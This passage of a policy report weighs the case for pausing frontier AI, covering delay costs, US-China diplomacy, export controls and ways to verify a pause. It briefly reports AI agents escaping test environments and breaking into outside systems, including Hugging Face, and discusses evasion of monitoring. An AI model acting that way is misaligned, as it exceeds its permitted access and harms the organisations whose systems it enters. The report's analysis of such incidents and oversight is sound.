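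He thinks a long pause gets worse with time, because each further year of safety research adds less than the one before while the ban becomes harder to maintain. By one estimate of the brain's computing power, 10²⁴ operations might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. MIRI's draft treaty sets its ceiling at the same number, and that much computing cost only about $1 million in 2023. As the cost fell further, a ban would need more and more surveillance. A stable world government might keep the ban for so long that people came to see technological standstill as normal and never built advanced AI.

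Barnett's position was milder than this may suggest. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, and was open to licensing powerful systems and requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance. If an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, he would prefer a global police state to letting it happen.

Alexander thinks it "silly to worry about world dictatorships" in the pause debate, because global treaties usually fail through lack of signatures or lack of effect. He also thinks voters who dislike AI would turn against a ban once it interfered with their laptops. But he takes the possibility of a very long delay seriously, and observes that people a century ago would have thought only a police state could stop California from building houses. He puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thinks that without AI there is a greater than 50% chance that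 within a century humanity will be either dead, most likely from engineered diseases, or in steep decline. He still thinks short, carefully designed pauses could greatly improve the odds.

The two parts of Barnett's case are in some tension. If only a police state could sustain the ban, and most governments would refuse to create one, the ban would probably collapse before it became permanent, though it might still last long enough to do damage. After the debate, Manheim was mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but not that governments would indefinitely keep a rule that everyone agreed was irrelevant.

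People who want a halt are roughly seeking a delay of more than ten years with no fixed end. They disagree with Barnett about whether governments would recognise when researchers had made AI safe, and whether they would then end the halt. The MIRI draft is vulnerable to Barnett's objection because its articles set no conditions for ending the halt. Finke's fixed initial period would address much of this objection.

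The same worry applies to pacing when a regulator controls the speed. An agency could keep extending the waiting period in Amodei's proposed law until it amounted to a ban. There is almost no such risk when a company sets its own waiting period.

### Delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs these deaths against the danger from AI, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about in his 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. He now compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. The paper takes a "person-affecting" view, here meaning that it counts only the interests of people who already exist.

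Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. If launching it immediately had a probability *x* of killing everyone, the average remaining life expectancy would be (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

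This compares launching now with never launching. When people can also wait, the calculation changes. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the probability of catastrophe if launch happens today, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that probability. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

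or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In words, people should wait until the lives that further safety work would save no longer outweigh the ordinary deaths in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
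| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In this model, long delays make sense only when the danger is high and safety work reduces it at a moderate or slow pace. If safety work is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting has little point. The best delay also depends on other assumptions. With a 50% risk and safety progress of 1% a year, it rises from zero to 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the year before. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life today, the best delay falls back to zero.

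A more detailed version separates the period before AGI (artificial general intelligence, which Bostrom defines loosely) from the period between building it and fully deploying it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI is built, when researchers can study the real system and use its help. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety work reduces it by 5% a year until then. The best pause after AGI arrives lasts about nine months, or 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50%. If someone could also speed up the approach to AGI, the best choice in the model in both cases is to do so and launch 3.7 years earlier than otherwise. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

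Bostrom opposes early and long pauses more than pauses in general. He favours a late, short pause, similar to the surgical pause from the 2023 debate. The weakness of both is that developers may not know when they are on the verge of dangerous AI. Bostrom's model also assumes that all the danger comes at launch. But agents that OpenAI was still testing internally attacked Hugging Face, so the period before deployment may not be a safe time to wait.

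The delays in the table are also probably too short. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of 8.2 billion people. With safety progress of 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile under his formula until the risk has fallen to about 19%. At today's death rate, it would be worthwhile until the risk was about 6%. For a starting risk of 20%, the best delay would then be several years instead of eight months, even allowing for a death rate that rises as the people now alive grow older.

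Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead by pausing, because that needs no new regulator and ends on its own. A national moratorium that exempts security work could move AI development into the military. A tightly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, since development could not continue anywhere. But he writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse all things considered.

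In an earlier, more cautious calculation, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warned that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take larger gambles.

### A break-even calculation

A simpler sum shows what the dispute turns on. Suppose that 60 million people die each year and that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths. A year's delay then costs 30 million lives. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people alive today, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by

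30 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37%,

or roughly 0.4 percentage points. If a year's delay cut the risk from 10% to 9%, it would save far more lives in expectation than it cost. If it cut the risk from 10% to 9.9%, it would cost more than it saved.

| Assumption | Lives lost per year of delay | Fall in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 60 million | 0.73 points |
| AI would prevent half | 30 million | 0.37 points |
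| AI would prevent a tenth | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| Half, also counting 82 billion future people | 30 million | 0.03 points |
| Half, also counting a trillion future people | 30 million | 0.003 points |

Future generations matter so much because they would lose everything from extinction but very little from a year's delay. Anyone who gives them substantial weight will accept a long delay for a tiny gain in safety. But many people doubt that someone who never exists has lost anything, and for them the first three rows are the relevant ones.

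Counting years of life instead of lives can also reduce the required fall in extinction risk. If AI cured diseases but the people it saved lived only ten more years, while the average person would lose 40 years to extinction, the required fall would be about 0.09 points. If everyone would live for 1,400 years, as Bostrom assumes, the people who die during a delay lose as much as anyone else, and the required fall stays at 0.37 points.

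Supporters of a halt can reply that much of the benefit does not require frontier models. MIRI's draft treaty leaves existing systems in use and allows exceptions for medicine, so a halt might allow much less than half of the preventable deaths. But supporters want a halt that could last for decades. At 30 million lives a year, a 20-year halt would mean 600 million deaths. To justify that for the sake of people alive today, the halt would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 7 percentage points. This would be impossible by the estimate of someone who puts the risk at 5%, while someone who puts it at 50% would need the halt to remove only about a seventh of the risk.

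Of the arguments against pausing, the one about lives lost to delay applies most directly to pacing, because a day's delay does the same harm whatever causes it. A slowdown that delayed AI's benefits by six weeks would lead to about 3.5 million more deaths, but it would need to lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.04 percentage points to offset them.

These calculations assume that delaying AI by a year delays its benefits by a year. That would hold even if drug trials took a fixed number of years, because a cure would still arrive a year later. But if the arrival date depends on the capacity to run trials, faster AI would not bring the cure sooner, and slowing AI down would cause fewer deaths than these calculations suggest.

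### Adaptation may matter more than speed

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. A central idea in the paper is that people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will do more than progress in capabilities to determine how fast the effects arrive.

They do not oppose a pause in the way that Belrose does. They write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts". They object more narrowly to treating slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe, and to defending existing arrangements for their own sake, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

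Kapoor and colleagues think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics share a belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, which leads both groups to concentrate on how quickly capabilities improve. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued against that belief in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a separate species.

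In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show what they would do instead. Enthusiasts may say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and sceptics may answer that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about trials, but ask how to make testing faster, for example by simulating part of it on computers, and how to reform the agencies that oversee it.

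They take a similar approach to danger. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend on aligning every model or keeping it out of the wrong hands. They favour many defences at once, and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. One example is finding and fixing flaws in widely used software, which protects people whether an attack comes from a criminal, a hostile state or a misaligned AI.

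Opponents of a pause also have evidence that recursive self-improvement may be further off than many forecasts suggest. In a first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on long, messy tasks. This evidence weakens the case for an immediate halt only somewhat, because much of the work of improving AI can be scored, for example by how fast a program runs or how well a model predicts text. Agents could speed up that work a great deal even if they never wrote a good paper.

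A strong reply from supporters of a pause is that institutions delay good uses of AI more than bad ones. Hackers can use a new system without the approval a hospital would need. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to wait for any organisation to adopt them. Resilience may also have limits. MIRI's doubts about defending against biological weapons apply here too, and a superintelligence intent on taking control would be even harder to defend against.

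Reform and better defences take years, so people who want them have a reason to want AI capabilities to grow more slowly in the meantime. But campaigns for a treaty or a speed limit on AI development compete with that work for attention and political effort, taking up legislators' time that could have gone into protecting hospitals and power grids. Neither measure protects those systems by itself, so on this view the value of a slowdown depends on how much of that work gets done before it ends.

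## Whether rival companies and countries would stop too

Most opponents of a pause predict that if the leading American companies stopped, others would overtake them within months, and that if the United States stopped, China would take the lead. Supporters of a halt predict that rivals who understood the danger would agree to stop together if each could check that the others had stopped.

Both predictions could be right, because a rival might take advantage of a pause it expected to be short and still accept a joint pause it could verify. Rivals' current behavior is therefore good evidence of how they would respond to a pause by one company or country, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a joint pause, which neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly proposed.

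### How far the companies have moved

The companies' positions changed quickly in 2026. Before Anthropic's June report, Altman had dismissed Anthropic's approach to policy as "fear-based marketing", according to Fudan University. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, published the same week as the report, argued that democratic governments had to set the rules for AI, rather than companies acting alone. Three months later Altman agreed with Amodei that progress should slow, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Musk also backed Amodei, so the heads of three leading companies endorsed a slowdown within days of one another.

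A series of accidents probably explains much of this. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. In the two-developer game, such incidents raise each side's estimate of *p*, the probability of catastrophe. Public pressure also rose after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that people could die if AI development did not slow down.

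The companies promised much less than their leaders' statements suggested. Anthropic and OpenAI offered short delays and access for outside evaluators, and they can end both whenever they like. Musk's endorsement came with no commitment. Senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta had signed the July statement on pacing, but as individuals.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes opposing pressures at work on a single day, 29 September. OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent in everyday life, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic outlined a path to a valuation above $2 trillion but warned that its technology could pose existential risks. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Delaying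 a listing is costly, though less so if a company can raise private money in the meantime.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On the same day, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems that surpass people.

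The text takes up one page, with a second for signatures. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
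3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but creates no legal requirements itself. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

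A company could keep every promise in the Accord and still develop AI as fast as it can, because none of the four layers limits speed or sets a point at which training must stop. The Accord is more useful as groundwork for a pause, because its controls apply during training as well as after release, and outside auditors could one day give each company evidence about the others. But neither Amazon, Microsoft nor any Chinese developer has signed it.

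### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side in AI talks with China, sees no need for the government to help companies slow down. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's management and said laboratories could slow their research at any time (Hong Kong Economic Journal, 2026). He is right that each laboratory could slow its own research.

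It is unclear whether laboratories may legally agree to slow down together, because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Intending to protect the public is a poor defence under the Act. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price because it thought cheap work would endanger the public. The court held that competitors could not justify such a ban by arguing that competition was dangerous.

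Even talks between companies can be legally risky, because a company that knows its rivals' training schedules can adjust its own to match. Shared safety standards are easier to defend legally than an agreement to slow down, so it is safer for companies to sign something like the Accord than to agree on the slower progress that several of their leaders say they want.

Officials could promise not to prosecute, but that would not stop private lawsuits, in which a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses. Congress could pass an exemption, but American companies would still face European law. A legal limit on every company would avoid the problem and would also cover companies that would never have volunteered.

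The Trump administration has shown little interest in such a law. When asked about regulating advanced AI, Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice, which also enforces the antitrust laws, as the main guardrail (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

The US government can quickly take a frontier model out of use with a single order. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer, according to Fudan University. The order used export-control powers and did not restrict training.

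### What Washington and Beijing say about slowing down

Trump has suggested that the United States would not stop, although people who ask whether China would stop tend to take American willingness for granted. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "I want to keep it that way", adding that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Collins 2026, TechRadar). A government that sees AI this way may prefer a race to a joint pause, even one that inspectors could reliably verify.

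China called the proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering and malicious competition "will only disrupt the process of global AI governance". China was responding to a particular plan. In his essay, Amodei said that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and he wanted democratic countries to agree among themselves before approaching China. China could reject that plan and still accept a limit that applied equally to both sides. Two weeks later, President Xi Jinping said in Washington that AI should stay "always under human control". The phrase commits China to very little, but Xi probably would not have used it if his government wanted to dismiss the whole subject.

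Chinese experts have given more detailed reasons for doubt. The Fudan University analysis argues that no state is inclined to restrict itself, and that states could use companies' calls for a pause to compete with each other. Developers would also produce several generations of models while governments negotiated, so a treaty might limit capabilities that were already out of date.

The researchers also find Anthropic hard to trust. They cite a Financial Times report that the company had sent six engineers to the US National Security Agency to help it use Anthropic's Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. A company that helps American spies while asking everyone else to slow down does not look neutral from China. This gives China good reason to distrust a pause run by American companies, but it matters less for a treaty with inspectors from both countries.

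The analysis also says that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups work on AI, so no pause could cover them all. This objection is weaker against a pause on frontier training, which currently needs far more chips than most of these groups have.

### From the Washington summit to Shenzhen

In September 2026, China and the US discussed AI for the first time within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that he hoped the two governments would agree on the main dangers, including rogue agents and attacks by non-state groups.

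Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". Neither government agreed to limit training, research or the release of models.

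The White House said that China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's statement still called it "AI", according to the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). This difference could matter in a negotiation. The Future of Life Institute is campaigning to prohibit superintelligence and leave other AI alone, but in official American usage a ban on "super intelligence" would now cover all AI.

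Before the next meeting, Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had announced who would staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

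Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The clearest result was an agreement, as described by Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also gave a narrower version, that no *major* military operation should begin without human involvement, which would allow quite different things. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

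The diplomacy has therefore produced contact between officials but no restraint on development. That is more than existed a year earlier. Scher and colleagues outline a six-stage path towards a treaty, with secure channels between officials in the second stage. The incident channel might supply part of that stage, but the stage also includes advance notice of large training runs, which is missing, as is the chip tracking from the first stage. An incident channel also does little to show whether the other side is racing, because it tells a government only about accidents that its rival chooses to report.

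The Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but their belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The record up to December fits her view well. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Export controls as leverage and as an obstacle

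The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The best chip Chinese buyers can get with a licence is the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new limits also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese organisations rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

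These controls could help bring about a joint pause. They make it harder for China to win a race, so China would give up less by stopping. They also give the United States something to offer, much as MIRI's draft treaty uses access to chips to attract members. And if the controls preserve an American lead, the United States can use some of that lead to work on safety.

But a rival that is behind has the least reason to accept a freeze. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, at some levels of danger the leading state pauses and the trailing state races to overtake it. If the United States tightened chip controls while asking for a pause, China could reasonably suspect that the pause was meant to keep it in second place. Controls also push China to make its own chips, which the United States would find harder to count or withhold. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying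 to build its own supply.

He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If so, American leverage will last for a while. But Chinese models are not years behind the best American ones, despite a shortage of good chips.

The controls could become a bargaining tool if Washington offered to relax them in return for limits it could check. Bessent, however, says that the military agreement has nothing to do with competition. He also told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. As long as that is the policy, the controls are a way to keep the United States ahead.

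### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

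None of these limits development, but a pause would need disclosure and independent checks, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. A British initiative might also be easier for China to join than one designed in Washington or by an American company.

The Compact may come too late. Amodei warned in September that agents capable of catastrophic damage might exist within 6 to 12 months, and negotiating the Compact could easily take longer. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). If other countries reason the same way, each may wait for an agreement that nobody has begun to carry out.

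### Developers outside the agreement

Anyone planning a pause among the leading developers would also have to consider the developers just behind them. Many of those developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. In cybersecurity, open-weight models are six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

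Suppose that the leaders stop for *T* months, that the followers start *g* months behind, and that the followers then advance at a fraction *r* of the speed at which the leaders would have moved. By the end of the pause, the most advanced AI in the world will be behind where it would otherwise have been by

*g* + (1 − *r*) × *T* months,

up to a maximum of *T*. For a pause of 12 months, this gives:

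| Speed of the followers | 3 months behind | 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 3 months' delay | 6 months' delay |
| Three-quarters speed | 6 months' delay | 9 months' delay |
| Half speed | 9 months' delay | 12 months' delay |

If the followers were three months behind and kept up their full speed, a year's pause by the leaders would delay the frontier by only three months, and the leaders would lose their lead. A pause of three months or less would be much safer, because the followers would not overtake the leaders before it ended, and the frontier would be delayed for the whole pause.

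It is unclear how fast the followers would progress if the leaders paused. Followers can copy published methods and train their models on the outputs of better ones, but they would lose those advantages once they caught up and had to develop new methods themselves. If they caught up after three months at full speed and then moved at half speed, a year's pause would delay the frontier by seven and a half months. The gap between publicly available models understates the leaders' advantage. Anthropic, for one, has held back new frontier models from general release, and followers can't easily copy a model they can't use.

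People can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and nobody can recall it. If downloadable models stay as far behind the leading models in cybersecurity as they are now, then by about the spring of 2027 one may match what OpenAI's Astra could do in September 2026. This gives the leading developers a reason to use a short pause to strengthen other people's defences, but it also weakens the case for a long pause that covers only those developers.

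A pact between the American and Chinese governments would solve much of this problem, because they could bind Amazon and the makers of Kimi as well as the leading labs. Scher and colleagues expected that if both countries stopped, the next competitor would need about two years to catch up. That competitor may already be at work in Europe, where the French company Mistral released a trillion-parameter model in October.

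### What the public wants

Voters may push governments further than leaders want to go. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable.

The poll suggests that an American politician who proposed a conditional ban would not face a hostile public. It is weaker evidence that the public would support a pause by the United States alone. The question concerned superintelligence, which many people associate with science fiction, and described a condition that sounds reasonable to almost anyone. It did not ask people to imagine China continuing or to accept slower medical progress. A campaign group also paid for the poll. A better test would offer the same choice to two random halves of a sample, but tell one half that China had not agreed to stop. If support held up, it would show that voters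 worry less about falling behind than their president does.

### Evidence that would change the picture

Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run until at least January 2027, which offers an early test of whether rivals will slow down too. If other leading companies announce delays, or at least don't bring their training forward, one company's restraint will look less futile than critics assume. If they use those weeks to overtake Anthropic, it will find another delay harder to justify. Company promises would also be more credible if Google and Meta accepted a limit on speed, or if Congress passed an antitrust exemption and the companies used it to agree on something stricter than the Accord.

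Signs that governments are willing to stop would include advance notice of large training runs, a published threshold for incident alerts, or an American offer to exchange chips for limits that both sides could check. China could also show willingness by ordering one of its companies, on safety grounds, to delay a powerful model or keep its weights private. Willingness would seem less likely if the Miami summit produced another statement of principle with no procedure, or if either government failed to report a serious incident once the channel was working.

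Whenever the leading companies slow down, the gap between their models and the best open-weight models will help show how much the followers depend on them. If the gap closes at the usual rate, the followers don't depend much on the leaders, and a pause that leaves them out can't achieve much. If the followers slow down too, a few companies could delay the whole field for longer than their lead suggests.

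## Whether a pause could be verified and enforced

If the United States and China agreed to pause, each would want to detect a breach by the other early enough to respond. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are, whether they are training new models or only running old ones, and whether anyone is still doing forbidden research. Chips are the easiest to check because they come from a handful of factories and use a lot of electricity. Much of the research needs only a few people and a small computer cluster, so it is the hardest to check.

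| Method | What it detects | Maturity | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing from their declared owner or site | Makers keep sales records, but no international registry exists | Chips sold before the registry began |
| Data-centre inspection | Extra or missing chips at a known site | Long used in arms control, untried in an AI treaty | Sites that nobody has declared |
| Workload classification | Training on declared chips | Cloud companies use a similar method against hidden cryptocurrency mining | Training that resembles ordinary use |
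| On-chip mechanisms | Where a chip is, or which model it runs | Needs much more research | Tampering, and older chips without the feature |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Ready now | People who lie or stay silent, and research done by AI |

### Finding the chips

A chip registry would record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip. Governments could begin registering chips at the factory, because very few companies make them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung as examples. The most advanced factories also depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The manufacturer would report each chip's serial number and buyer, and later owners would report every move or sale.

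Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Sales records would account for many of them, but owners have resold some, scrapped others and smuggled a few across borders. Even if a registry missed only 1% of a million Nvidia H100 chips, the missing 10,000 could perform 10²⁵ operations, ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, in under two weeks at full speed.

Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres, count the chips and compare serial numbers with the registry. They could also check the electricity supply. If a site uses far more power than its declared chips need, it probably contains undeclared ones. For undeclared sites, governments would rely on satellites, electricity records and spies. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allow each side to use such methods and forbid the other to interfere with them.

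A treaty could also give inspectors the right to visit a suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows such inspections at any facility in any member state, and the state cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no country has ever requested one. A legal right to inspect is therefore not enough, because a government must also be willing to make a public accusation that might prove wrong.

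A chip's response time could help show where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 km away. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. The method can show that a chip has left a region, but it can't distinguish one building from the next, and it fails if someone extracts the key.

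### Telling training from ordinary use

The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, so counting chips is not enough to verify a pause. Workload classifiers are programs that infer what chips are doing from signs such as power draw, memory traffic and the identity of the user. Pretraining usually keeps thousands of chips working in sync for weeks, while customer use rises and falls through the day.

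Training by reinforcement learning is harder to tell apart from serving customers, because most of the computation is much the same. A classifier that looks only at power and memory use might confuse the two. Inspectors could instead take a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights and check later that it hasn't changed, but they would need access to the model and some assurance that the company was showing them the right one.

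A stricter method would use chips built to run only models on an approved list. This resembles the digital locks on films and software, which have a poor record against determined users. The chip would also have to prove which model it was running, and Scher points out that this is difficult while so much of the hardware and software is proprietary. Approving models would also be hard, because nobody can yet show reliably that a model is unable to do forbidden research.

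### Checking for forbidden research

Scher belongs to the MIRI team that wrote the draft treaty and uses that treaty as a starting point. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* examines how governments could check compliance with limits on AI research, especially within signatory countries. It does not specify which research to forbid. It considers three possible violators: a state with a secret data centre, an established AI company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or small groups with strong convictions and little money.

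Algorithmic research can require discouragingly little computing power. About half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers trying to improve frontier models will eventually need a bigger, more visible cluster. The number of people with the necessary skills is also fairly small, perhaps tens of thousands.

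The paper lists 28 measures:

- Eight are for secret projects, including rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants and sting operations.
- Twelve are for declared organisations, including resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers and advance registration of research plans.
- Five check what declared chips are doing.
- Three try to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from being developed or spreading.

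Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission is one model. It gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add asylum for whistleblowers' families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. Lie detectors would add little because their reliability is unproven, though a suspicious result might justify a closer look.

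An AI system could check all the code at a declared company and report only whether it found a violation, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would need to know that the system had received all the code and that nobody had tricked it. A similar system could check customers' and staff's requests to models, to catch anyone using AI for forbidden research. Many AI companies already filter requests in this way, but proving to a foreign government that no requests bypass the filter would be much harder.

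Perhaps the cleverest proposal is to have inspectors check every training run on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. Someone who discovered a better algorithm on a small secret cluster would want to use it on a large one, where inspectors would notice it. These checks would greatly reduce the value of small-scale cheating, but would do nothing about a country that also has a large secret cluster.

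Scher regards secret data centres as the most difficult challenge, one that grows as AI takes over AI research. A secret project today needs skilled people, any of whom might reveal it. Once AI can do their work, the project would need only chips and a capable enough model. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but a small model on a home computer is harder to find than a person. Scher also acknowledges that several measures are not ready, that governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that it is uncertain how easily countries could verify such limits.

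An agreement could greatly slow research without detecting every violation, because a ban would also discourage people who are never inspected. Scher offers a speculative guess that if frontier research became a crime, total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because companies and investors usually obey the law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Resident auditors are one of the few items on Scher's list that AI companies have begun to try. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six evaluators received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. METR publishes the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent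 chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the results but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, explains why such access matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release. Testing at that stage could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. An outsider who sees only the finished model also can't tell whether the developer's monitoring covers all internal use of the model.

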